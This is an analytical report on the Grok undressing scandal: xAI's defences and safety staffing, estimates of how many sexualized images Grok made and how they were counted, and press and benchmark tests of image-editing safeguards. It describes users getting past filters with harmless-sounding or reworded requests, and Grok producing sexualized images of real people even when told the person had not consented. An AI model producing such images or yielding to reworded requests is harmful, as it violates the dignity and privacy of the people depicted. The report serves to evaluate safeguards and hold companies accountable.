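X and xAI's main defence was that users cause the harm. They told the Canadian regulator that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. Most of the US state laws that Ding and colleagues read take a similar approach.

xAI's terms already banned the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. Its filters screened both requests and finished images, and it compared images with databases of known CSAM. X Corp. said it had searched for offending posts from 28 December onwards, suspended accounts for repeated or serious violations and reported some of them to the police. By 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. An X representative said the company "always complies with the UK law", according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*.

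xAI later went further and took a user to court for making CSAM with Grok. The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* treats the lawsuit as an acknowledgement that the tool could still make such material. That is a fair inference, but it doesn't make the lawsuit wrong. Someone who deliberately makes sexual images of a child deserves punishment whatever the state of the software.

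Punishing users can't replace a safeguard, because a suspension comes after the picture exists. Users also made so many requests that no police force could follow up more than a small fraction. xAI's ban on "pornographic" depictions didn't clearly cover bikinis and underwear, which is what most of the public replies showed.

The defence is weaker still because Grok's public account, not the user, published the picture. A programmer pointed out, in a comment reported by Ars Technica, that users could not delete an image from that account if it turned out to be inappropriate, so X was threatening to punish people for posts that only the company could take down.

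The companies also told the Canadian regulator that "adversarial users" had deliberately got around the safeguards with harmless-sounding wording. Some surely did, but blunt requests to undress women had worked in May 2025 and again in December. "Adversarial" is a fair description of users who found an obscure way past a filter, but hardly of those whose plain requests worked.

### Decisions inside xAI

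The best-known claim about xAI's preparations is that its safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues reported this figure on 2 February 2026, citing two people whom their newspaper did not name, and wrote that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. xAI and Musk did not respond to the newspaper's detailed questions, and nobody has publicly confirmed or corrected the figure.

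The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons. X had its own safety staff, and others at xAI handled product safety, so two or three is not the number of people who worked on sexualized images. Such a small team does suggest that xAI put few resources into anticipating misuse in general. In early December, weeks before X added the editing button, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. The article doesn't establish why they left.

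The account also cites two unnamed people who said X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Two people also said that those teams struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI, although the two companies had the same parent by then. One explained that X's main defence against CSAM compared uploads with a database of known images. A newly edited picture would not be in that database, so the old system would not automatically catch it.

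xAI had also become more willing to handle sexual material. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip such content when labelling examples, to avoid teaching the chatbot to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, according to two people, one of whom was told that it was fine to label AI nudes of people. Here the newspaper has a document as well. It obtained a waiver, confirmed by two former employees, in which xAI warned staff that their work would expose them to sexual content. The waiver shows that xAI planned to work with such material. It does not show that anyone planned to undress real people, and both companies deny ever having intended that.

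Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk and whom Grok depicted in degrading sexualized images, told the newspaper that Musk was "intimately involved" in programming Grok and could stop the abuse on his own. She said he used to show her his messages to xAI's engineers. She spoke on the record and had unusual access, but she was also in a custody dispute with Musk and had sued xAI in January, so her account is not neutral.

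The privacy assessments that the companies gave to the Canadian regulator are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or motives. X Corp. had assessed the model it used from December 2024 but did not update that assessment to include Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the launch and more than two months after the scandal began. xAI assessed Grok in general but never examined the public account separately, arguing that the account involved no new processing of data and was only another way of reaching existing services.

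That may well describe the software correctly, but it leaves out the effect on the depicted person, for whom a public picture under her own post is very different from a private one on a stranger's phone. In its assessment, xAI mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail but rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk given the existing safeguards. The regulator noted that xAI had not considered what would happen if large numbers of people tried it at once. This is consistent with the anonymous accounts of a company that gave safety little thought, though it can't confirm the headcount.

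After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building systems to detect abusive content.

### Eight months, then nine days

About eight months passed between 404 Media's article and the January restrictions without an effective fix. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, first contacted X on 5 January, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Ofcom had asked X and xAI how they were complying with British rules. X announced its block nine days after the regulator first contacted it.

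The contrast overstates how much Ofcom achieved alone. X and xAI say they began work on 28 December, before Ofcom wrote to them, and made their first block on 8 January. If so, the first block came eleven days after they started and only three days after Ofcom contacted them. Other governments were also pressing the company. French ministers went to prosecutors on 2 January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and California announced an investigation on the day of X's announcement. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most.

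For most of a year, publicity did not lead xAI to make a lasting change. A news report in May led to refusals that soon lapsed. A complaint in June was viewed 27 million times but brought no effective fix. NBC had counted the same number of views for the Swift images, which prompted Microsoft to act within hours. Warnings from X's own safety staff, if the anonymous accounts are right, had no lasting effect either.

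Technical difficulty only partly excuses xAI. Grok began refusing some of these requests soon after the first press report, and in January the company greatly reduced such images on the public account within days. Blocking a few phrases is easier than blocking every wording, and the change of model in July may have undone whatever xAI had fixed in May. But to make the fix last, xAI could have tested the new model for a fault that newspapers had already described.

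xAI also had more to lose from strict limits than Microsoft had. It had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected, so each new limit took away something that set its product apart. That made complaints from people outside its customer base easier to ignore until the number of images became enormous and governments threatened to cut off access to the product. Both happened in the same fortnight, which makes it impossible to tell from this case whether either would have been enough.

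The change worked better on the public account than elsewhere. In its January update, AI Forensics still found problematic images on Grok's app and website. Those images are much harder for outsiders to count, and xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way of counting them itself.

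## How many sexualized images Grok made: the estimates and their methods

Grok's X account posted its images publicly, so outsiders could count them. Four groups of researchers did so around the new year. One estimated that the account posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, and another estimated about 3 million sexualized images of anyone in eleven days. All the estimates depend on how the researchers defined "sexualized".

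### Four counts of the public account

Paul Bouchaud of the European non-profit AI Forensics published the first of these estimates on 5 January 2026. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed about 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images made by Grok's account, all from 25 December to 1 January and not filtered by content. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled each image with the apparent gender and age of anyone shown and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. People in minimal attire appeared in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people looked like women. In 2 per cent of the images, someone looked 18 or younger.

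Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the check would reveal large classifier errors but not small ones. A second model classified at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts as image requests. In its later policy paper, AI Forensics described all 50,000 as image requests, which may overstate their number almost fourfold. The mistake doesn't affect the percentages for images, which come from the separate collection of 20,000.

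Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, followed the account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. She counted about 6,700 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying", according to a Bloomberg report republished by The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The other five leading websites for AI undressing averaged 79 new images an hour. That comparison probably exaggerates Grok's lead, because "sexually suggestive" can include bikini pictures that undressing sites are unlikely to host. Bloomberg didn't describe Oh's software or her exact definition, so her count is the hardest of the four to check.

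For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million Grok images posted on X from 31 December to 8 January contained sexualized imagery of women. They got the total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. To estimate the sexualized share, they ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41 per cent most likely contained sexualized imagery of women, and applied that share to the total.

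*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), gives the largest estimate. It puts the number of sexualized images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January at about 3 million, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. It classified the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). CCDH counted an image as sexualized if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation; a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing; or sexual fluids.

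### From 20,000 images to 3 million

The extrapolation takes one multiplication. CCDH's software marked 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, which is 65 per cent. The exact total behind its rounded "4.6 million" works out at about 4.62 million, so:

- all sexualized images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- sexualized images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

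Each picture in the sample therefore stands for about 231 pictures on X.

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. For the 65 per cent share, it is 0.34 percentage points. A margin of about two standard errors on either side gives a 95 per cent range of 2.97 to 3.03 million images, or 1 per cent either way.

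The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 pictures. The same formula gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The published figure of 23,338 is too exact for such a small sample, but "about 23,000" is a fair summary.

These ranges don't account for labelling errors. CCDH reports an F1 score of 95 per cent for its classifier, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that fit the definition) and recall (the share of fitting images that were flagged). If precision and recall are equal, false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is correct. But an F1 of 95 per cent is also possible with perfect recall and a precision of about 90 per cent, which would put the real total near 2.7 million. With perfect precision and a recall of about 90 per cent, it would be about 3.3 million. Labelling errors could therefore move the total by about 300,000 images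 in either direction, ten times as much as sampling error.

CCDH's researchers also manually reviewed the images of children to confirm that the people shown were clearly under 18. This removes many false alarms but can't recover images that the software missed. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson called the whole sample "manually reviewed", but CCDH's published method describes manual review only for the images of children.

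### Why the definition matters more than the sample

CCDH estimated that 65 per cent of Grok's images were sexualized, and the newspaper estimated 41 per cent. Across 4.4 million images, the difference is more than a million, about 35 times CCDH's sampling error.

Much of the gap arises because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, while CCDH counted images of anyone. If women made up 81 per cent of CCDH's sexualized images, as they did of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's collection, CCDH's share for women alone would be about 53 per cent, which would account for half of the gap.

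The other half probably comes from differences in what each classifier treated as sexual. CCDH's definition covers any photorealistic person in swimwear, even in a plain holiday picture. Conger and colleagues link to OpenAI's moderation tool, which is designed to flag sexual material and probably leaves many ordinary swimwear pictures unflagged. They also aimed for a conservative estimate.

Counting only images of women, Bouchaud's figures give about 43 per cent (53 × 0.81), close to the newspaper's 41. The two studies got similar results using different models and mostly different days, so probably around two in five of the account's images showed a woman in a sexualized way or wearing very little. CCDH's higher share is consistent with this because it covers more people and more kinds of picture.

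### Whether the hourly and total figures agree

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total estimated |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% | 161,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | 200,000 |
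| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Photorealistic sexualized images of anyone | 65% | 273,000 |

The three estimates, expressed as daily volumes, differ by no more than a factor of two. That is reasonable agreement about the scale, given their different definitions and dates.

Oh's estimate fits less well with the others because it has the highest share of sexualized images but the lowest daily volume. If her 6,700 images an hour were 85 per cent of the account's output, the account was posting about 189,000 images of all kinds a day, while the Tweet Binder total averages about 490,000. It seems more likely that her collection missed many images than that she chose a quiet day, because X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. If her collection did miss many images, 6,700 an hour is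 too low.

The newspaper's and CCDH's totals for all images are consistent, and comparing them helps to date the surge. CCDH's period began two days earlier and contained about 200,000 more images, which suggests around 100,000 a day on 29 and 30 December. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images for the nine days up to 30 December, which leaves about 16,000 a day for the first seven days. If the two totals are comparable, the surge had begun before Musk shared his bikini picture on 31 December, and the daily average then rose about fivefold again.

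In December, the content detection firm Copyleaks estimated a rate of one non-consensual sexualized image a minute, according to The Christian Post's *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged in 2025*. This early estimate looks far too low beside the other figures. Grok's account posted an average of 24 images of all kinds a minute from 22 to 30 December, and about half of the images in Bouchaud's overlapping collection showed people in minimal attire. Copyleaks may have used a stricter test, since it was estimating non-consensual images.

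### How many of the images were non-consensual

CCDH didn't analyse the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph or a picture of an invented person. It also couldn't tell whether a real person had agreed to the image or was already wearing a bikini in the original. Some of the 3 million images will be of users who asked for pictures of themselves, but an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

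Indirect evidence suggests that many of the images showed real people. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of users who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post. This figure covers all mentions, including ordinary questions, but words about bikinis and removing clothes were common in the image requests. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6 per cent of the images, so Bouchaud concluded that most of the people shown were probably regular users or minor influencers. However, Gemini can't recognise every public figure, and some of the people it didn't recognise may not have been real.

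A revealing original photo doesn't imply consent either. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that users took her pictures as permission to sexualize her in ways she hadn't agreed to. She had posted a notice refusing such edits, but it didn't stop them. CCDH's data don't distinguish cases like hers from those in which users edited pictures of themselves.

Nobody has measured what share of the images were non-consensual, but the total would be small only if that share were tiny. If a quarter of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't agreed, that would be 450,000 images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. A deepfake sex video isn't comparable in severity to a bikini picture, but the difference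 in volume is large.

The counts also can't be converted into a number of people depicted, because the same person can appear more than once. The forum's 43,000 videos depicted 3,800 individuals. On X, a 23-year-old student who gave her name to Bloomberg as Maddie found that two strangers had altered the same photograph of her in succession. Bouchaud's 20,000 images were requested by 8,500 users, but nobody has published a similar figure for the people depicted.

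### The images of children are not a count of CSAM

People have often treated CCDH's figure for children as a count of criminal material. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that researchers had found Grok creating "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds". But CCDH counted sexualized images of children under its own definition, which includes swimwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, has also blurred the distinction, calling Grok "a child-porn generator" when speaking to Klasfeld (2026) in *Saturday Rewind*.

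Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported on 8 January that the Internet Watch Foundation had found sexualized and topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 on the dark web, allegedly made with Grok. The foundation, the British body that classifies such material for law enforcement, judged these images clearly illegal, but it had found no clearly illegal images from the Grok chatbot on X.

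Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, states by contrast that the public account's output included CSAM under US and international law. This doesn't necessarily contradict the foundation, which spoke only about what it had found by early January. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos of her*, also reports an abuse survivor's allegation that Grok made new illegal images from pictures of her. Some of CCDH's 23,000 images may well be CSAM in some countries, but its count can't show how many.

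The remaining images can still do harm. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that one picture in the sample was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to put her in a bikini, which is humiliating for her however a prosecutor would classify the picture.

Bouchaud's 2 per cent figure has been misunderstood in a similar way. It covers about 400 images of people who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, so it can include 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud checked the images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. A colleague at AI Forensics described the figure carefully to The Independent, but the headline was *X users generating sexual images of children as young as 13*.

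A rate of 30 images in 20,000 is less than a third of CCDH's. Applied to 4.62 million images, it would give about 7,000 sexualized images of apparent minors, compared with CCDH's estimate of 23,000. The studies cover different days, and CCDH also counted sexual poses and included boys. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty, because a young-looking adult can pass for 17 and an invented person has no actual age. The evidence supports an estimate of "thousands" with some confidence, but the 23,000 figure depends on CCDH's definition and method. It excludes about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which CCDH estimated separately.

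### Deleted posts, private images and the companies' response

Researchers who collect posts after the fact miss posts that have already been deleted. Bouchaud gathered the images on 2 January and found most still online, so early deletions probably had little effect on the overall percentages. Deletions could matter more for pictures of children, which X had the strongest reason to remove. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 such images in CCDH's sample were still in public posts, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Red Hot Cyber reports that images from removed posts remained accessible through direct links.

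All four counts leave out standalone Grok. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the public replies. It passed images of suspected minors to the French authorities. Outsiders can't estimate a total from these conversations because they can't draw a random sample of private ones. Grok as a whole must have made more sexualized images than any published total, by an unknown margin.

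Researchers also have difficulty getting access to X. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the research group AlgorithmWatch complains that X blocked its work on AI-generated sexual images. X and xAI did not respond to requests for comment from Conger and colleagues, and X did not respond to Bloomberg. Musk's denial in January concerned only naked images of minors, which none of the counts measured.

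Musk has a long-running dispute with CCDH. He sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X; a court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. Klasfeld reports that the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, has also sanctioned Ahmed over his criticism of Musk. This conflict gives CCDH a motive to choose a broad definition, and its definition is broad. But CCDH published the definition along with its sample counts, so readers can allow for its breadth, and the newspaper still found 1.8 million images using a narrower test. X and xAI could best narrow the remaining uncertainty about the public account, because they can match its images to the requests and original photographs.

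## Whether the restrictions held, and what rival tools did with similar requests

Most of the public evidence on whether X's restrictions of 14 January 2026 held comes from journalists, who sent Grok anything from one request to a few dozen and recorded the results. Their tests suggest that Grok's public account improved a good deal, but that other ways of using Grok kept producing sexualized images of real people for at least two weeks.

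### Grok in the two weeks after the announcement

Reuters ran the largest of these tests, which The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes in detail. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and of one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and falsely told Grok that the photographs showed a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit. Everyone pictured was taking part in the test, so the reporters could make these claims without harming anyone.

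Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests from reporters, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter described a colleague as a survivor of childhood abuse who did not consent. Grok generated images of the man in a bikini, and continued after the reporter wrote that the colleague had seen them and was crying.

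These figures don't show whether the warnings had any effect, because Reuters reported how many of the successful requests contained a warning but not how many of the ten failed requests did.

The first round also began on the day X announced its restrictions, so xAI may not have finished installing them. The second round, on 27 and 28 January, is a better test, and in it Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a new model, a new policy or chance. Chance is quite possible, since two samples of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten if nothing had changed. But two weeks after the announcement, Grok was still fulfilling most requests from users who said outright that the person had not agreed.

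Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it did not respond, returned a generic error or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated. Drawing a different person at least spares the real one, whether or not xAI intended it.

Between the two rounds, on 26 January, CBS tested Grok on a photograph of one of its reporters, who had consented. According to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*, Grok produced pictures of the reporter in a transparent bikini in both the free standalone app and the Grok tool for verified users on X. It did so on a device in Britain and when the testers used a VPN, which disguises a device's location, to appear to be in Belgium or the United States.

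X's public promise covered "the Grok account on X", but CBS could have used either that account or the private chat on X. If it used the private chat, X had not broken the promise, but the result would still conflict with the companies' statement to the Canadian privacy regulator that the block also covered the private chat and standalone Grok. Since Grok complied in all three locations, either the geoblock did not work or xAI thought that bikini pictures were legal in all three.

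According to Grok's reply to CBS News, it treated the edit as fiction because it had not identified the person in the photograph. The reply is weak evidence of xAI's actual rules, but such a rule would protect famous people better than private ones, because a model is more likely to recognise a famous face.

Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images on the scale of early January, according to Reuters. As early as 14 January, CP24's *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) quoted a group that had seen "inconsistencies in the treatment of pornographic content generation" between Grok's public replies on X and private chats on its website.

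Grok's safeguards may also have protected women better than men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the new safeguards stopped some of the more obvious requests but other wording still got through. Two-thirds of the Reuters testers were men, and the published totals do not separate results by sex. If xAI tuned its filters mainly to pictures of women, who were most of the targets in December and January, the Reuters rates would overstate how often Grok still undressed women.

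### Old images on Grok's website, and new ones

In June, WIRED journalists went through hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The women were celebrities and one politician, and users had made the material with Grok Imagine. Some showed nudity or sexual acts. Some was photorealistic, and the rest was animated or obviously synthetic.

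xAI was therefore hosting such images in June, but Grok may have made some of them before the January restrictions, because the website hid the dates. Some links had appeared on X only days before WIRED found them, but the images themselves could have been older. The website also kept users' creations private by default, so nobody can estimate from the public links how much else it hosted.

Hosted images are easier to deal with than new ones, because a company can inspect what it already publishes without guessing what users will ask for next. After WIRED asked about the material, it disappeared from Grok.com, and the links to it disappeared from X. xAI could have searched its own public pages without waiting for a journalist to ask. X's safety team had already responded to a similar NBC report in April, saying that it prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes without consent or undressing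 real people with its tools. One video shared on X showed Ashley St. Clair, who had been suing xAI since January, dancing in a bikini.

WIRED's report was more favourable to xAI on new images. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users on Reddit and on deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter limits. Their complaints are useful evidence because people who want to make such pictures have no reason to exaggerate xAI's strictness. However, the complaints don't show how often Grok refuses such requests. Henry Ajder, who has tracked sexual deepfakes for nearly a decade, said that Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools.

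A small test supports the same conclusion. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts an experiment, published by the Guardian on 1 October, in which Grok declined to remove a woman's dress but offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear. The offer suggests that Grok had refused because of nudity rather than a lack of consent. It does not prove that Grok would have put a real woman in underwear, because the woman in the picture was AI-generated and the account describes an offer rather than a finished image.

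### What the rivals' refusals show about Grok

Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. The Independent does not report how many requests they received.

The requests stated that the person had not consented. Three competing systems turned them down, and Grok itself refused seven times. At least for requests this blunt, xAI could have done much better with the technology available in January 2026.

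The Reuters test was easy to pass, however, because the reporters told the tools that the person in the photograph objected. Someone who wants to humiliate a colleague has no reason to mention this. A tool could refuse when a request mentions a lack of consent, yet edit the same photograph for a user who says nothing about it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how the rival tools would have handled a request that simply asked for a bikini.

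In another comparison in June, WIRED gave rival chatbots requests like those behind the material it had found on Grok.com. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one request but responded to another with a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Claude's refusal is not evidence about whether image tools can feasibly block such requests, because Claude does not generate or edit images and Anthropic gave up nothing by declining. The refusals by ChatGPT and Meta AI are more informative because both can make images.

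Neither test measured how many harmless edits, such as a user's own beach picture, the same tools turn down.

### Bikini pictures from Gemini and ChatGPT

A few weeks earlier, in December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using two rival tools, Gemini and ChatGPT, to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit thread where users traded methods for doing this with Gemini. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another supplied it. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED reported them, and it banned the forum. In WIRED's own limited tests, basic requests in plain English worked on photographs of clothed women.

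Google replied that its policies prohibited using its tools to make "sexually explicit content", which hardly answers the complaint, because a bikini picture is usually not explicit. OpenAI said that earlier in 2025 it had loosened some limits on showing adult bodies in nonsexual situations. Unless a company adds a separate check, relaxing a filter for customers who want holiday pictures of themselves also relaxes it for anyone who uploads a photograph of somebody else.

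OpenAI also said that its policy forbade altering another person's likeness without consent and that it could ban users who made explicit deepfakes. The policy wording quoted in NDTV Profit's *Obscene Content* is narrower, covering the use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obviously fake picture might fall outside that rule even if it humiliated the person in it.

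ChatGPT's behaviour seems to have changed quickly. When a journalist tested it in early January, it replied that it could not edit photographs of real people to put them in sexualized clothing, and later that month it declined the Reuters requests. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, a brief digest of news coverage, reports that both companies tightened their safeguards after the Grok scandal and that OpenAI fixed a vulnerability in ChatGPT, but it does not describe what Google changed. The evidence for a product change is therefore fairly weak, and differently worded requests could explain part of the difference between WIRED's results and the later ones.

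If OpenAI and Google did tighten their tools, they did so before anyone had shown abuse of them on anything like Grok's scale. They had just seen a competitor face investigations and national blocks over similar pictures, which may have influenced them more than WIRED's article about their own products. The scale of abuse on ChatGPT and Gemini is unknown because both return pictures privately to the user, leaving researchers no public feed to count from.

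gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported in October that security researchers had found a method that fairly consistently got nude images out of OpenAI's and Google's newer models. This is a weakness in their safeguards, but a company bears more blame when its tool produces such images in response to plain requests, as Grok did in December, than when specialists have to discover a technique to get them.

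The Guardian's October experiment also showed that some tools define intimate edits narrowly. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab at once. Gemini first refused for lack of consent, then produced a picture of her with uncovered hair after the reporter reworded the request.

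A picture of a hijab-wearing woman with her hair uncovered would not meet most definitions of a sexualized image, but she may feel exposed by it. ChatGPT responded later in the conversation that such a picture could violate her privacy or religious practice. Gemini's first answer came closest to requiring consent, but that requirement did not hold when the request was reworded. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment.

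### Meta's Instagram feature

Meta withdrew one feature of its Muse Image tool within days, before anyone had reported a wave of sexualized images. The tool, launched in July 2026, could generate images and edit photographs. The feature let users tag a public Instagram account in a request and make a new picture from that account's photographs. According to Rediff's *Meta launches Muse Image AI* (2026), Meta switched this on by default for public accounts, though their owners could opt out in Instagram's settings. Critics warned of deepfakes and impersonation, and pointed out that many people would never know the setting existed.

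*Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026) describes Meta's feature as a way to make deepfakes of any public account that a user mentioned. Meta removed it on Friday 10 July, less than a week after launch (*Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, AsiaOne, 2026). The published criticism was about what people might do with the feature, so Meta acted on a risk, whereas xAI restricted Grok only after users had made a huge number of sexualized images.

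One likely reason is that the people at risk were Meta's own users. Influencers and other creators depend on their public image for income, and they could complain directly to Meta, which needs their posts for Instagram. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many of the women Grok undressed also used X. Meta launched its feature six months after the Grok scandal, when executives could have predicted where the criticism might lead. It also kept its new product and gave up only one way of using it.

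Withdrawing the feature did not stop people from saving a public photograph and uploading it, and the person pictured then has to rely on Meta's filters. Llama declined the Reuters requests in January and Meta AI declined WIRED's in June, but both tests came before Muse Image, so they don't show how the new generator handles such requests.

### Small press tests and one large benchmark

The Reuters percentages are less precise than they look. Even if its first 55 requests had been a random sample of similar requests, Grok's true rate of compliance could plausibly have been anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. The sample was not random, because nine people wrote the requests, sometimes as a series in one conversation, and a chatbot that has granted one request may be more likely to grant the next. A company can also change its model from one day to the next without telling anyone.

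Refusals need to be interpreted just as cautiously. A system that declined all 55 requests could still comply with about 5 per cent of them in the long run. If users made a hypothetical 100,000 such requests a day, that would mean about 5,000 images a day. Press tests don't measure how many requests users make, so they can't show how many people a tool harms. They also leave out children, because a journalist who tested a tool with a child's photograph could create a sexualized image of that child.

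In November 2026, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test. The researchers assembled 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, across 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. They paired every picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three reduced risk, such as blurring private details; and three asked for something harmful. The researchers ran all 5,940 combinations through four systems: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT Image, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one a commercial service and the other running on their own computers.

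| Share of edits allowed | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen service | Qwen run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral instruction | 89.4% | 93.2% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Safe picture, harmful instruction | 13.1% | 18.5% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral instruction | 75.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% | 100% |
| Unsafe sexual picture, all nine instructions | 24.4% | 14.8% | 38.1% | 100% |

The second row is the closest to nudification, which starts from an ordinary photograph and a harmful request. Gemini and GPT Image refused most of these edits, while Qwen allowed nearly all of them. This supports the conclusion from the Reuters test that refusal depends largely on which safeguards a company chooses to install. But the row combines all 11 categories, including spam and political content, so it doesn't measure how often these systems would undress someone.

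Gemini and GPT Image relied mainly on the text. When the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the picture was safe. GPT Image refused every edit that used one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although a moderation tool had rated the two instructions equally risky. Yang and colleagues think it was reacting to particular words rather than their meaning. This supports the suspicion that the Reuters requests were unusually easy to refuse because they made open statements about consent.

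The main exception was sexual content. The systems were far less willing to edit a picture that was already sexual, probably because developers have been building nudity detectors for more than a decade. Checking uploads for nudity does little to prevent nudification, because the uploaded photograph shows a clothed person. Running the same detectors on the finished image can help, although a detector built to find nudity may not flag a person in a bikini.

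The benchmark also gives some idea of how often the tools refuse harmless requests. On 200 ordinary photographs from another collection, Gemini blocked 3.6 per cent of the harmless edits and GPT Image blocked 0.7 per cent. Those rates are low enough for a company to accept, but none of the harmless instructions involved changing clothes, where a strict filter would make most of its mistakes. GPT Image was also more permissive with these photographs, allowing 31.5 per cent of the harmful instructions.

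Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system returned an edited picture but not whether the picture was harmful, so some edits they counted as allowed may have been harmless. They did not include Grok or Meta's tools, and none of their instructions mentioned consent. No known published test has tried a large set of undressing requests on Grok and its main rivals under the same conditions. The claim that Grok was worse therefore rests on the press tests, which all support it but can't show how much worse it was.

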